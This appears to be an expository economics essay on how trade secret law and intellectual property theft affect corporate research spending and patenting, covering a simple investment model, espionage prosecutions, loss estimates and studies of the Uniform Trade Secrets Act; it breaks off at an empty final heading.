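# How trade secret protection and intellectual property theft affect corporate research and development

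## Why theft might lower research spending, and how economists measure it

Companies pay for research because they expect to profit from the results. A firm that develops a stronger adhesive, or a cheaper way to make a drug, has an advantage until its competitors catch up, and the profits from that period cover the cost of the research. Theft shortens that period, so a firm that expects to lose its results may do less research. Or it may do as much as before but restrict access, move the laboratory to another country, or patent what it used to keep secret. Economists have studied these responses through changes in trade secret law, known cases of espionage, exposure to cyber theft, and patent reforms. AI developers now face the same choice, since anyone who copies a system's model weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the system without paying to train it.

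### Secrets and patents

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Searle takes essentially this definition from the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property in *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets* (2021), a review for the UK's Intellectual Property Office. Recipes, source code, test results and customer lists qualify. Even failed inventions can qualify, as Cunningham and Kapacinskaite point out in *Keeping Invention Confidential* (2025).

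To get a patent, an inventor must publish the technical details of the invention. In return, the inventor gets a legal right to exclude others from making, using or selling it for a limited time, according to the National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026). A trade secret needs no government approval and has no expiry date, but it lasts only as long as the owner can keep it secret.

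A patent holder can stop a competitor who developed the same idea independently, but the owner of a trade secret can sue only over misappropriation, which means taking, disclosing or using the secret by improper means, such as bribery, breach of contract or espionage. Competitors may legally discover the secret on their own or by buying the product and taking it apart. Searle notes that this is one reason firms favor secrecy for production processes, which outsiders rarely get to inspect, and patents for products.

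Economists use the word appropriability for the extent to which a firm can keep the profits from its own inventions. This depends only partly on law. In *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel list ownership of specialized complementary assets as a factor alongside the strength of protection. A thief who has the formula but no factory or sales force may not take much business from the inventor.

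In surveys, firms usually rate secrecy as more important than patents. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, used a US Census Bureau survey that reached more than 40,000 firms a year from 2008 to 2015. In the raw sample, 52% of firms rated trade secrets very or somewhat important, and 35% rated utility patents (the ordinary kind, for inventions) that highly. These shares include firms that do no research, which made up 47% of the sample, though other authors sometimes quote the 52% as the share among US firms that do research. The error makes little difference, because an earlier version of the study, *Innovation and Appropriability* (2023), found similar shares among firms that do research. Among all US firms with five or more employees, the shares drop to 14% and 5%, because most firms have no inventions to protect.

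Official US figures for 2022 also show that more companies rate trade secrets very important than patents. *Importance of types of intellectual property protections*, published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, covers companies that performed or funded at least $50,000 of research. Of these companies, 45.5% rated trade secrets very important, compared with 28.1% for utility patents. The gap varies a lot by industry. It was wide among software publishers (45.0% compared with 16.2%) and narrow among makers of pharmaceuticals (64.7% compared with 59.2%), where patents are strong. Searle reports that in the UK, 70% of firms that develop new products or processes protect them with secrecy.

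These survey answers are opinions, and firms may be reluctant to discuss their secrets even in a confidential survey. For patents, at least, the opinions match behavior. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that firms that called patents very important were about five times as likely to have one as firms that called them unimportant. Patents also matter even if firms rate secrecy more highly. Mezzanotti and Simcoe estimate that the 1.4% of US firms that obtain patents do 87% of the country's private research.

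### A model of research under the risk of theft

Suppose a firm spends R on research and earns A·R^b from it. A stands for how productive the research is, and b, a number between 0 and 1, makes the returns diminish, so that the second million dollars brings in less than the first. With probability p someone steals the results, and the theft costs the firm a share d of its earnings. The firm chooses R to maximize

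(1 − pd)·A·R^b − R.

At the best choice of R, the last dollar of research brings in exactly one dollar of expected earnings:

(1 − pd)·A·b·R^(b−1) = 1, which gives R = [(1 − pd)·A·b]^(1/(1−b)).

Without theft, pd is zero. Dividing the budget with theft by the budget without it cancels A·b, and what remains is the factor by which the risk changes research:

(1 − pd)^(1/(1−b)).

If there is an even chance of theft (p = 0.5) and theft would cost a fifth of earnings (d = 0.2), the expected loss is 10%. With b = 0.5, the exponent is 2, and 0.9 squared is 0.81, so research falls by 19%, nearly twice the expected loss. The result is sensitive to b, with research falling by 14% if b = 0.3 and by 41% if b = 0.8.

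Suppose A is 20, with amounts in millions of dollars. Without theft, the firm spends 100 on research, earns 200 and nets 100. Under the threat of theft, it cuts its budget to 81, expects to earn 162 and nets 81. If it had kept the budget at 100, it would have expected to earn 180 and net 80. Cutting research by $19 million therefore makes the firm only $1 million better off and avoids little of the loss from theft. Modest costs of dismissing researchers and rehiring them later would be enough to make the firm keep its original budget, so the 19% is best read as the cut it would make if adjusting the budget cost nothing.

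The model also leaves out the fact that research projects often can't be scaled down. A drug trial costs C, is worth V if it goes ahead, and can't be run at four-fifths of its size. The firm runs it if (1 − pd)V exceeds C. With the same 10% expected loss, a trial that costs $100 million goes ahead if it is worth more than about $111 million. A trial worth $150 million therefore proceeds as planned, while one worth $105 million is dropped, though it would have gone ahead without the threat of theft. For research of this kind, the threat stops only the marginally profitable projects.

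Firms can also spend on security to lower p, the chance of theft. In the running example, halving p to 0.25 raises the best attainable net profit from $81 million to about $90 million, so the firm would pay up to $9 million for that reduction. Its research budget would also rise back to about $90 million. Legal protection can partly substitute for security. Searle notes that it reduces the need to over-invest in physical and digital defenses, which frees money for other uses, including research.

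A firm that doesn't invest may fall behind its rivals and lose profits it already has. The formulas above leave out this loss. If the loss is L, the firm runs the trial when (1 − pd)V + L exceeds C. It would therefore run the $105 million trial, which the risk of theft had ruled out, if L were more than $5.5 million. In an industry where falling behind is ruinous, a firm would keep investing unless theft took nearly all of the value of its research.

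Finally, p depends on how much there is to steal. *Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) models this. One firm is searching for a breakthrough that it cannot patent and that may be impossible. A competitor can't make the breakthrough but can turn it into a product, and it decides at the start how much to spend on infiltrating the searcher. The searcher grows more pessimistic with each month of failure and may eventually give up. The more likely it thinks spying is, the sooner it gives up. Rearranging the model's payoffs gives the term 1 − pd again. With the numbers used above, the searcher would need odds of success about 11% higher to keep going than it would without spying.

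Chen and colleagues also show that stronger patents can reduce innovation. A larger reward, for instance from a stronger patent on the final product, makes the searcher more persistent but also makes spying more attractive, and the extra spying can outweigh the extra persistence. There is also an opposing effect, because a searcher who gives up early leaves less to steal. The result is theoretical and assumes two firms, undetectable spying and a winner who takes the whole market, so it does not establish how often stronger patents reduce innovation in practice.

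### Closer rivals, and what a firm can change

Theories of competition lead to two opposing predictions about how theft affects research. The first, which goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, is that theft discourages research because it erodes the profits firms hope to earn by being ahead. The second is that theft encourages research because it helps rivals catch up, and a leader with a close rival has more reason to innovate than one with a comfortable lead.

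Theft can raise or lower research spending, because a firm's incentive to do research is the difference between what it earns if it innovates and what it earns if it doesn't. Suppose a firm earns 50 from its current product and would earn 80 from an improved one, so the improvement is worth 30. If a thief copies the current product, the firm might earn only 20 from it, but 70 from the improved version, which is still secret. The improvement is now worth 50, so the firm has more reason to do research than before the theft, provided it can still fund it. But if the firm expects the thief to take the improved version too, it might expect to earn only 35 from it, which reduces the gain to 15. A past theft can therefore increase research, while the expectation of another can reduce it. Studies of espionage victims mostly measure a mixture of the two effects, since a firm that has lost one secret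 has reason to worry about the next.

The scale of research is how much a firm spends on it, or whether it undertakes a project at all. The organization of research is how the firm guards, locates, staffs, patents or publishes the work at a given level of spending. In the model, R is the scale, and organization affects p, d and A. Letting each engineer see only part of the design lowers p, but it may also lower A if engineers learn less from one another. The firm could then get less from the same budget. A study that finds no change in spending can therefore miss changes in organization.

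### How economists try to isolate the effect

Thieves target firms that have something worth stealing, so a simple comparison would probably find that victims of theft do more research than other firms. That would not show that theft encourages research. Economists therefore look for an event that changed the risk of theft for some firms and not for others.

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of an event by comparing the change in a group it affected with the change in a group it did not. Suppose the state of Northland strengthens its trade secret law in 2000 and the state of Southland leaves its law alone. Five years later, average research spending per firm has risen from $10 million to $12 million in Northland and from $10 million to $11 million in Southland. The estimated effect of the law is $2 million minus $1 million, or $1 million per firm. This estimate depends on the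 assumption that, without the stronger law, spending by Northland's firms would have grown as much as spending by Southland's.

An event study tracks an outcome, here the gap between the two states, in the years before and after a dated event. If the gap stays near zero through the 1990s and opens in 2001, the law is a plausible cause. If it had been widening since 1996, something else was already driving it. In a placebo test, the economist repeats the calculation where there should be no effect. She can pretend that the law passed in 1995, look at spending on delivery vans, or randomly label as "reforming" some states that changed nothing. If these tests often produce a gap of $1 million, a gap of that size after the real law is weak evidence that the law had an effect.

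Some problems remain even after all of these tests. Northland may have introduced a tax credit for research in the same year. Or its law may have led firms to move research there from Southland. If each Southland firm moves $500,000 of research to Northland, the method yields an estimated gain of $1 million, even though total research has not changed. Searle considers natural experiments of this kind fairly robust but warns that the groups may differ in unobserved ways.

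Changes in the law are also an imperfect measure of theft. A new statute changes what an owner can do about theft but may change the chance of theft only slightly, so a small effect of the law is compatible with a large effect of theft itself. Studies of actual thefts measure that effect more directly, but the thefts that come to light are not a representative sample. Chen and colleagues note that firms report only a small fraction of cases because they don't want to reveal their weaknesses. Court records also leave out cases settled privately. Researchers also have difficulty choosing which date to use, because the theft, its discovery and its announcement can be years apart.

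### Why patent counts mislead

Many studies measure innovation by counting patents, which are public, dated and easy to count. This is a serious problem in research on trade secrets, because stronger protection can lead firms to keep inventions secret instead of patenting them. Suppose a firm makes 100 inventions a year and patents 40. After a new law makes secrecy safer, it makes 110 inventions and patents 33. Its patent count would fall by 17.5% even though its innovation rose by 10%.

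Firms can easily switch between secrecy and patents because a product rarely depends on a single invention. *Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017) models products as combinations of technologies, some easier to reverse engineer or invent around than others. A firm can patent some parts and keep the rest secret, and a stronger secrecy law leads it to choose secrecy in borderline cases. The threat of theft should lead it to patent those parts instead, since a thief gains little from stealing what the patent office has already published. A firm's patent count could therefore rise while it is cutting its research.

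It is less clear how much firms actually switch between patents and secrecy. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade Secrets*, studied US inventors after courts made it easier for employers to block moves to rivals, and they attribute part of the measured fall in innovation to a shift from patents to secrecy. But Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that firms that value secrecy also tend to value patents, and they interpret this as a sign that firms do not or cannot substitute one for the other. That interpretation seems too strong, because a firm with many inventions will care about every kind of protection. This would produce the same correlation even if each firm switched some inventions between patents and secrecy whenever the law changed.

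Research spending counts the same whether a firm patents the result or keeps it secret, but a change in bookkeeping can look like a change in research. In the 2023 federal survey, according to NCSES, some companies stopped counting expenses that did not meet the official definition of research, and reported spending was meaningfully lower than it would have been under their old practice. Such a change biases a comparison between states only if firms in one state made it more often than firms in the other.

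## Who takes trade secrets and what the losses are estimated to be

In the model above, the effect of theft on research depends on p, the chance of theft, and d, the share of earnings a theft costs the firm. Nobody has measured either well. Court records cover only the thefts that someone discovered and took to court, surveys of German companies give rates from 9% to 81%, and the highest estimate of national losses is thousands of times the lowest.

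### Insiders and outsiders

A trade secret can reach a competitor through an employee, a business partner or an outsider. Employees need the secret to do their jobs and may take it with them when they leave. Suppliers, customers and joint-venture partners often receive it under a contract that limits what they may do with it. Outsiders have to break in or bribe someone who has access.

Malicious insiders were the most common route for theft in the known cases that Friedman, Mack-Crane and Hammond (2013) collected in *Cyber-enabled Competitive Data Theft*. They drew the cases from Justice Department press releases, government reports, congressional testimony and academic studies, and kept those with some estimate of the harm. Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2021), in *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, call the movement of key staff between companies the main source of leakage. The engineer Anthony Levandowski's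 move from Google to Uber, for example, led to a lawsuit between Uber and Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. But leakage is broader than misappropriation, because engineers who change jobs may legally use their general skills and experience.

Some civil defendants are large companies. Alma Economics' *Economic Impact of Intellectual Property and Knowledge Assets Theft from Cyber Attacks* (2025), a study for the UK government, describes a small British manufacturer whose technology a large US firm copied and sold in the late 2000s. The manufacturer laid off most of its workers while it pursued the case in US courts, and eventually won an eight-figure award.

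Insiders probably account for a larger share of trade secret lawsuits than of thefts. A company that suspects a former employee knows whom to sue, can cite a contract and can check which files the employee downloaded. If it suspects a foreign hacker, it may not know who the hacker was or have a court in which to sue. Suppose employees and hackers each commit 50 thefts, and companies sue over 25 of the employees' thefts but only two of the hackers'. Employees would then account for 93% of the lawsuits but only half of the thefts. In the UK, even cases that reach court are hard to count, because many are brought as breach of contract claims, according to Alma Economics.

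### Prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act

The Economic Espionage Act (EEA) of 1996 made trade secret theft a federal crime in the US. Its Section 1832 covers theft for the benefit of anyone other than the owner. Section 1831, on economic espionage, carries heavier penalties but requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant meant to benefit a foreign government or its agents.

Prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act are rare. *Economic Espionage as Reality or Rhetoric* (Dreyfuss and Lobel, 2016) reports only 11 in the first five years, when the Attorney General's office had to approve each one, and 124 by 2012. *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) reports 253 cases with 419 defendants between November 1996 and June 2021, or about ten cases a year. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), a study conducted jointly with the Chinese American organization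 Committee of 100, reports 190 cases and 276 individual defendants through 2020. Fang and Li's count is higher than Kim's mainly because they added 43 cases from press releases that their search of the federal court database had missed.

Many of these cases have no foreign beneficiary. By Kim's count, prosecutors accused 46% of defendants of stealing for people or organizations in China and 42% of stealing for Americans. Only 3% of the cases involved secrets from academic research institutions. In August 2020, the Justice Department gave a higher figure for China, saying that around 60% of all trade secret cases had at least some connection to the country, which is a looser criterion than having a beneficiary there. Fang and Li note that the department said about 80% of economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state.

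Economic espionage is also hard to prove, according to an analysis of nearly three decades of prosecutions by the legal news service MLex (Ritti, 2026, *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions*). In August 2026, a federal judge acquitted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage but upheld his conviction for trade secret theft (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Congress is considering changes to the statutory wording that has frustrated prosecutors.

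### Whether prosecutors are biased

People of Chinese descent made up 16% of EEA defendants from 1996 to 2008 and have made up a majority since 2009. Kim inferred ethnicity from names and found that 26% of defendants with Asian names either were never convicted of theft or pleaded guilty only to lesser offenses such as making false statements, compared with 11% of defendants with Western names. Courts also denied bail to defendants of Asian descent five times as often and punished them twice as severely.

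Kim goes too far in interpreting the gap in convictions as a gap in false accusations, because prosecutors sometimes fail to convict a guilty defendant. The growing share of Chinese defendants is also weak evidence of bias, since it could reflect a growing share of thefts. Fang and Li criticize an earlier version of Kim's study for not separating these explanations.

Fang and Li separate them with an outcome test, a method that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Suppose prosecutors charge Chinese suspects if the chance of conviction is at least 60%, but charge other suspects only if it is at least 80%. Cases with a chance between 60% and 80% would then go to court only if the suspect was Chinese. A larger share of the cases against Chinese defendants would fail, even if Chinese suspects committed more of the thefts.

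Fang and Li found this pattern in cases against defendants with Chinese names, which were more likely to end in dismissal or acquittal and led to guilty verdicts on fewer counts, although the indictments were harsher on average. A comparison of averages can mislead if one group has more open-and-shut cases, so Fang and Li repeated the analysis with only the arguably marginal cases, and the results held. The share prices of listed companies also reacted much less on the day prosecutors filed charges if the defendant was of Chinese descent, which Fang and Li take as a sign that investors considered those thefts less consequential.

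Prejudice is one of several possible explanations for these results. Prosecutors may accept a lower chance of conviction whenever they suspect a foreign government is involved, because they think such cases matter more, and this would affect Chinese defendants most. Evidence of that involvement is also likely to be abroad, where prosecutors can't easily get it. As for share prices, losing a secret to a company in China may do the victim less damage than losing it to its closest American competitor. A more convincing test for prejudice would compare Chinese and other defendants who faced the same charge and allegedly stole for the same kind of beneficiary.

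The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of the number of thefts. It rises when thefts increase, but also when the government assigns more agents to investigate them or takes on weaker cases.

### How common espionage is

Surveys can pick up thefts that never reach a court, but the results depend heavily on the sample and the question. *Nine percent of businesses fall victim to espionage* (Glitz, Kohaut and Möller, 2025) uses the 2023 round of a German survey that covers about 15,000 workplaces of all sizes and industries. In the previous five years, 8.9% of workplaces had a confirmed espionage attack, 7.3% had a suspected one, and 12% had at least one of the two. By contrast, Bitkom, a German industry association for information technology, reported in 2024 that 81% of the industrial companies in its survey had experienced data theft, industrial espionage or sabotage within the previous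 twelve months.

Bitkom asked about a shorter period, which should have made its figure lower. Company size explains part of the gap between the two surveys, because Bitkom surveyed about 1,000 companies with at least ten employees and €1 million in revenue, while the workplace survey includes shops and offices with a single employee. But size can't explain most of the gap, because even among workplaces with 200 or more employees, only 19.9% reported a confirmed attack.

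The wording of the question probably matters more. The security consultancy Corporate Trust used the same minimum size as Bitkom but asked about espionage and other leaks of information, while Bitkom also asked about sabotage. Of Corporate Trust's 356 companies, 29.1% reported an incident within three years. Companies that have suffered an attack may also be more willing to answer a survey about security, and Glitz and colleagues can't rule out such selection in either sample. This problem is less likely in the workplace survey, which is about employment in general, although only around 11% of the workplaces approached for the first time took part.

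Even 8.9% is too high as a measure of successful theft. Of the workplaces with a confirmed attack, 61.5% reported that hackers had attacked their computer systems, and some of them may have counted ransomware, which locks up data to extort money. Only 21.4% reported a theft of digital data, which is 1.9% of all workplaces. A further calculation puts the share of all workplaces that lost physical items such as documents, samples or machines at 1.7%, possibly including some of the same ones. However, these figures leave out thefts that the victims didn't notice.

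Of the firms that do research, 22.0% reported a confirmed attack, compared with 8.3% of other firms. Of the research firms that were attacked, 13.4% named the research department as a target, so about 3% of all research firms reported an attack on that department over five years. This is a low estimate of p, the chance of theft, because it excludes unnoticed thefts and because attackers most often targeted IT departments, which may also store research files. Both 3% and 22% are well below the 50% chance of theft in the running example. In the model, with the same 20% loss of earnings and b = 0.5, research would fall by about 1% if p were 3% and by about 9% if p were 22%.

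### Where the large loss estimates come from

The most widely quoted estimate is that trade secret theft costs the US and other advanced economies between 1% and 3% of GDP. *How to safeguard trade secrets* (Passman, 2014) presented it as the finding of a then-new report. The estimate uses other quantities as proxies for the thefts because nobody has counted them.

In 2017, the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property (the IP Commission) put the annual loss to the US at between $180 billion and $540 billion, which is 1% to 3% of an $18 trillion economy. Ciuriak and Ptashkina trace this range to a single study from 2014, so it does not independently confirm that study's estimate. American officials were using similar numbers even earlier. Dreyfuss and Lobel describe a 2012 FBI film, made to warn companies about espionage, that ends with the claim that trade secret theft costs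 the US economy $400 billion a year.

A 2018 report by Hosuk Lee-Makiyama estimates Europe's losses at up to €60 billion in growth, along with 289,000 jobs. It relies heavily on a study of East Germany, which found that industrial espionage had narrowed the country's productivity gap with West Germany. Ciuriak and Ptashkina calculate that this was worth about 0.3% of East German income a year.

Ciuriak and Ptashkina give two reasons why this result doesn't carry over to the European Union today. First, it measures what the thief gained. The two Germanies traded little and rarely competed for customers, so East Germany could gain a great deal while West Germany lost almost nothing. Second, East Germany was unusually well placed to benefit, because it had the industrial knowledge to use what it stole and its technology differed enough from West Germany's to make stealing worthwhile. They therefore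 treat the East German gain as an upper limit on what espionage is likely to transfer elsewhere.

They also give a much lower estimate, based on legal settlements, that puts the annual value of trade secret theft in the US at about $100 million, or 0.0005% of GDP. This is surely too low, since victims can't settle over thefts they haven't discovered, and many discovered thefts never lead to a claim. But the upper end of the proxy range is 6,000 times as large, and neither method can show where the true value lies between the two.

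### The UK government's estimate

An earlier British estimate, which the Cabinet Office published in 2011, put the cost of intellectual property theft through cyber attacks at £9.2 billion a year. It applied a probability of theft to the country's research spending and to companies' income from intellectual property.

Alma Economics instead compared sales growth at 78 UK companies in years with and without a malicious data breach, using about 3,500 companies with no recorded breach to account for general trends. Among companies with sales below £44 million, a breach reduced sales growth by about 16% in the year it happened. Among larger companies, the estimated reduction was about 2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

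The study then scaled these results up to the whole economy. In a government survey, half of UK firms reported a cyber attack or breach in the previous year. Of those firms, 13% suffered harm, and 7.7% of the harmed firms lost intellectual property or similar assets. Multiplying the three shares implies that 0.5% of all firms lost such assets. If 0.5% of small companies each lose 16% of their sales, small companies as a group lose 0.08% of their sales. They account for about half of private-sector output, so this is roughly 0.03% of GDP. Adding the larger companies brings the total to £1 billion for 2024, or 0.04% of GDP.

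The study's upper estimate is £8.5 billion, or 0.30% of GDP. Alma Economics reached it by leaving out the 13% and applying the 7.7% to every firm that reported an attack. This is hard to justify, because the 7.7% describes only firms that suffered harm. Alma Economics considers the lower estimate closer to the truth.

The lower figure is also uncertain. Small companies account for more than 80% of the estimated loss, and the result for them is based on 18 breaches. The data cover thefts of personal information as well as trade secrets, and one victim in the case studies is an accommodation and food business whose losses may have had nothing to do with trade secrets. The sample also leaves out companies that went bankrupt, which would make the estimate too low. But some of the victims' lost sales probably went to other British companies, which would make the estimate too high because those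 sales are not a loss to the country.

### Why losses don't measure lost research

Total losses from theft do not measure how much research companies gave up. In the earlier drug trial example, the firm runs the $150 million trial despite the risk, so a theft would add to the national loss without reducing research. Dropping the $105 million trial does reduce research, but it adds nothing to the total because there is nothing to steal. A country could therefore lose billions to widespread theft without doing less research, and fear of theft could reduce research in a country where few thefts occur.

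The value of what thieves take also differs from the harm they do. A stolen design may be worth millions and cost its owner nothing if the thief never uses it. Friedman and colleagues similarly argue that the harm depends on the industry. In 2013, they judged semiconductor companies less vulnerable than most, because a competitor with a stolen chip design would still need a very expensive factory. They considered financial firms more exposed, since a trading strategy can stop making money once others know about it.

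Friedman and colleagues therefore tried to model theft as lost growth instead of lost property. In their simulation of five industries, theft permanently slows an industry's growth, and investors respond by moving their money elsewhere. But the researchers scored the harm to each industry themselves, on a scale from 1 to 10, after reading case studies and interviewing experts. The simulation illustrates how theft could redirect investment, but it assumes that investors respond this way. Economists would have to examine actual research budgets to see whether they do.

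## The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, research spending and patenting

American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA) at different times, which allowed economists to study its effect on research budgets. The UTSA is a model statute that a national commission published in 1979 for the states to enact. It took effect in Minnesota in 1980, California in 1985, Illinois in 1988 and Ohio in 1994. Massachusetts adopted it in 2018, which left only New York and North Carolina without it, according to *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2019). For decades, some companies did their research under the Act while others did not, as in the earlier example of Northland and Southland.

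### What the Act changed

Before the Act, trade secret law came from court decisions, and some states had few or none. *Secrecy and Patents* lists two ways the Act gave owners more protection. The Act dropped the requirement that a business use the information continuously, so the results of an abandoned project could qualify as trade secrets. It also made acquiring a secret improperly illegal in itself, so an engineer who bribes a rival's employee for a formula breaks the law even if he never uses it.

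Under the Act, owners have three years to sue and can win punitive damages of up to twice their actual loss if the theft was willful and malicious (Hussinger and Issah, 2022, *Trade Secret Protection and R&D Investment of Family Firms*). Many states edited the text before they passed it. New Jersey, for example, altered it to fit its own case law, according to *Anything but Uniform* (2015), a lawyers' comparison of the state statutes.

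The economist Ivan Png turned these differences into an index. He scored each state in each year on six items:

- Business use: 1 if the law protects information that is not in business use, 0 if it doesn't.
- Precautions: 1 if the owner need not make reasonable efforts to keep the secret, 0 if the owner must.
- Acquisition: 1 if improper acquisition alone is illegal, 0 if the thief must also use or disclose the secret.
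- Time to sue: the number of years, divided by six.
- Injunctions: 1 if a court can bar the thief from using the secret for longer than it takes to cancel the thief's advantage, 0 if it can't.
- Punitive damages: the maximum multiple of the actual loss, divided by three.

The index is the average of the six scores. The Act most often raised it from 0 to 0.47, as it did in 21 of the 44 jurisdictions Png lists. The index rose from 0.22 to 0.47 in California and from 0 to 0.70 in Illinois. It fell by about 0.1 in both Arkansas and Pennsylvania, where Png rated the earlier case law more highly. Ganglmair and Reimers calculate that the average rise was 0.42.

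A company may have its headquarters in one state and its laboratories in several others. Png therefore looked up research sites in a commercial directory and averaged each company's state scores, weighted by its number of sites in each state. For a company with three laboratories in California and one in Illinois, the Act added (3 × 0.25 + 0.70)/4, or about 0.36, once both states had adopted it.

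### Research spending

The Act slightly increased research spending in some industries. In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) studied US businesses between 1979 and 1998 and found that research spending rose among larger companies and those in high-technology industries. The average company's spending rose 3.2% in pharmaceuticals and 3.1% in computers and office equipment. He found no significant change among makers of soaps and cleaners or of industrial machinery.

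These increases are small compared with the change in the law, which moved the typical state almost halfway up the index. A pharmaceutical company with a research budget of $100 million would have added about $3 million. In the model from the first section, with b = 0.5, a firm would have raised its budget by about 3% if the Act had cut the share of earnings it expected to lose to theft from 10% to about 8.6%. If the Act had eliminated theft, the firm would have raised its budget by 23%.

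But the average company wasn't fully exposed to the Act, because many laboratories were in states that hadn't adopted it. In Png's data on patents, the Act raised the average company's index by only 0.199. If exposure was similar in his data on spending, a pharmaceutical company with all its laboratories in a typical adopting state would have increased its research spending by about 7%.

Family firms seem to have increased research more than other firms when trade secret protection became stronger, especially in high-technology industries. Hussinger and Issah found this by using Png's index to study 224 large companies in the S&P 500, of which 64 still had a member of the founding family in a leading role. They attribute the difference to founding families' dislike of giving up control. Patents force these families to publish what they know, so a law that makes secrecy safer removes one of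 their reasons to avoid research. *Patents, Trade Secrets and Performance Aspirations in Family Firms* (Hussinger and Issah, 2025) supports part of this explanation with its finding that family-owned companies patent less and use trade secrets more.

But Hussinger and Issah classified the companies by whether the family was still in charge at the end of the study period. Families whose companies did badly may have sold or lost control before then, in which case the sample would overrepresent family firms that could afford more research. Data on 64 S&P 500 companies also can't show how a small family business would respond.

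### Fewer patents

Patenting fell while research rose slightly. In *Secrecy and Patents*, Png followed 793 listed manufacturers from 1984 to 1999. He estimated that the average rise in the index, 0.199, reduced a company's patent applications by 38.6% one year later. He held research spending constant, so the companies were patenting less of what they invented.

This figure depends heavily on the method. A state might pass the Act just when its industries are changing how they protect inventions, and a simple comparison would not separate the effects of the two. Png therefore used instruments, which are variables that help predict whether a state has the Act but should have no other connection with patenting. His instruments were three uniform laws from the same period, on the definition of death, the registration of federal liens and the fraudulent transfer of property. Legislatures that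 favor uniform laws tend to pass several, and a new legal definition of death probably would not affect patents. The method uses only the differences in trade secret law that these three laws predict.

Without the instruments, the estimated fall is 6.9% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Png suggests that other changes in the adopting states may have hidden the true effect. He also notes that the instruments give more weight to companies with laboratories in states such as Illinois, which passed several of the uniform laws close together, and less to those in California. The larger estimate may therefore be accurate for Illinois but not for the country as a whole.

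The instrumental-variable estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 1% to one of about 62%. The estimated fall shrinks to 17% and is no longer statistically significant among the 193 companies that existed throughout the period. But it stays between 34% and 44% when Png controls for state research tax credits and other technology programs, or leaves out software patents or defense contractors. Patenting probably fell, but the evidence that it fell by more than a third is weak.

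Png's estimate of the fall in patenting shrinks from 38.6% after one year to 24.6% after three and 5.8% after five. He explains this with a model in which a product combines several technologies. A company can quickly decide to keep its next invention secret instead of patenting it. Safer secrets also make more products worth developing, and each brings some patents, but this takes years. Ganglmair and Reimers found no such recovery. In their event study, patenting in adopting states followed a similar path to that in other states shortly before the Act, then fell steadily relative to them. Png's evidence for a recovery is weak, since his estimates from the third year onwards are not statistically significant.

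The response also differed between companies. The table gives Png's estimates for companies above and below the median on four measures.

| Measure | Change in patents, above the median | Change in patents, below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Profit margin | −47.9% | −4.3% |
| Research relative to sales | −40.2% | −4.4% |
| Revenue | −40.8% | −23.9% |
| Enforcement of noncompete agreements | −1.0% | −70.4% |

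Noncompete agreements bar employees from working for a competitor for a set time after they leave. Where courts enforced them, companies could already stop employees from taking secrets to a rival, so the Act may have added little. But the contrast between weak and strong enforcement depends on how Png measured enforcement. The table uses a rating of state law in 1991. With a rating from 2009, the falls are 24% under weak enforcement and 5% under strong, and neither is significant.

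Patents fell by 65% in general industrial machinery and by 88% in electronic components, which include semiconductors. The 88% figure is hard to believe and comes from only 64 companies. In pharmaceuticals, patents rose by 26%. Png's explanation is that chemists can analyze a drug once it is on sale, so companies can rarely keep its formula secret. Drug companies therefore had few patents to replace with secrets, and the additional products they developed led to new patents.

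Png found 3.1% more research in computers and office equipment but estimated 57% fewer patents, though the fall in patents isn't statistically significant. Patent counts alone would have been a misleading measure of research here.

### Hidden processes and later inventors

If companies were replacing patents with secrets, patenting should have fallen most for production processes, which are harder for outsiders to inspect than products. Ganglmair and Reimers tested this with 1.45 million patents, each with American inventors and owners who were all in the same state. They classified a patent as a process patent if at least one of its main claims described a process, and compared patent counts within the same technology class.

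The average state's adoption of the Act reduced process patents by about 5.0% and product patents by about 0.6%, though the second estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The method behind these estimates is poorly suited to the many patent classes in which a state has few or no patents. For the average rise in the index, a second method that is better suited to small counts also gives a larger fall in process patents (about 11%) than in product patents (about 3%).

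Ganglmair and Reimers also ran placebo tests in which they pretended that each state had adopted the Act one to four years earlier than it did. The share of process patents didn't change at the false dates, which makes it less likely that the states were responding to a shift already under way.

But the two studies differ on who responded most. Png's estimates are largest for big companies and electronics. Ganglmair and Reimers found the largest shift away from process patents among individuals and small firms, and in fields like chemicals and pharmaceuticals, with almost no shift in complex technologies such as semiconductors. The studies measured different outcomes, since Png counted all of a company's patents while Ganglmair and Reimers measured the share of patents that cover processes. Even so, neither pattern is firm enough to predict which industries a new law would affect most.

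When a company keeps an invention secret instead of patenting it, the company also withholds knowledge from later inventors. Ganglmair and Reimers could not observe the secret inventions, so they simulated the effects of secrecy. In their simulation, an inventor first decides whether a project is worth its cost and then whether to patent the result or keep it secret. A second inventor can build on the result only with access to it. If the result is patented, the probability of access is 2/3, because a patent reveals the invention but may also restrict its use. Without a patent, the probability equals the invention's visibility, which averages 0.375 for processes and 0.625 for products.

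If stronger protection leads companies to keep secret 100 average processes that they would otherwise have patented, the number that later inventors can build on falls from 67 to about 38. For 100 average products, it falls only to about 63. Stronger protection also encourages new inventions, and later inventors discover some of these despite the secrecy. But it would take about 78 additional processes of average visibility to make up for the 29 that became inaccessible.

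In the simulation, society benefits from some trade secret protection but is harmed by too much, and the best level is higher where research is expensive. These results follow from assumed probabilities and costs. The Act's actual balance of benefit and harm depends on how many new inventions it encouraged, which Ganglmair and Reimers call an open question. Wang (2023) also uses the states' staggered adoption of the Act to estimate how much trade secret laws reduce the flow of technology between firms.

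### What companies tell investors

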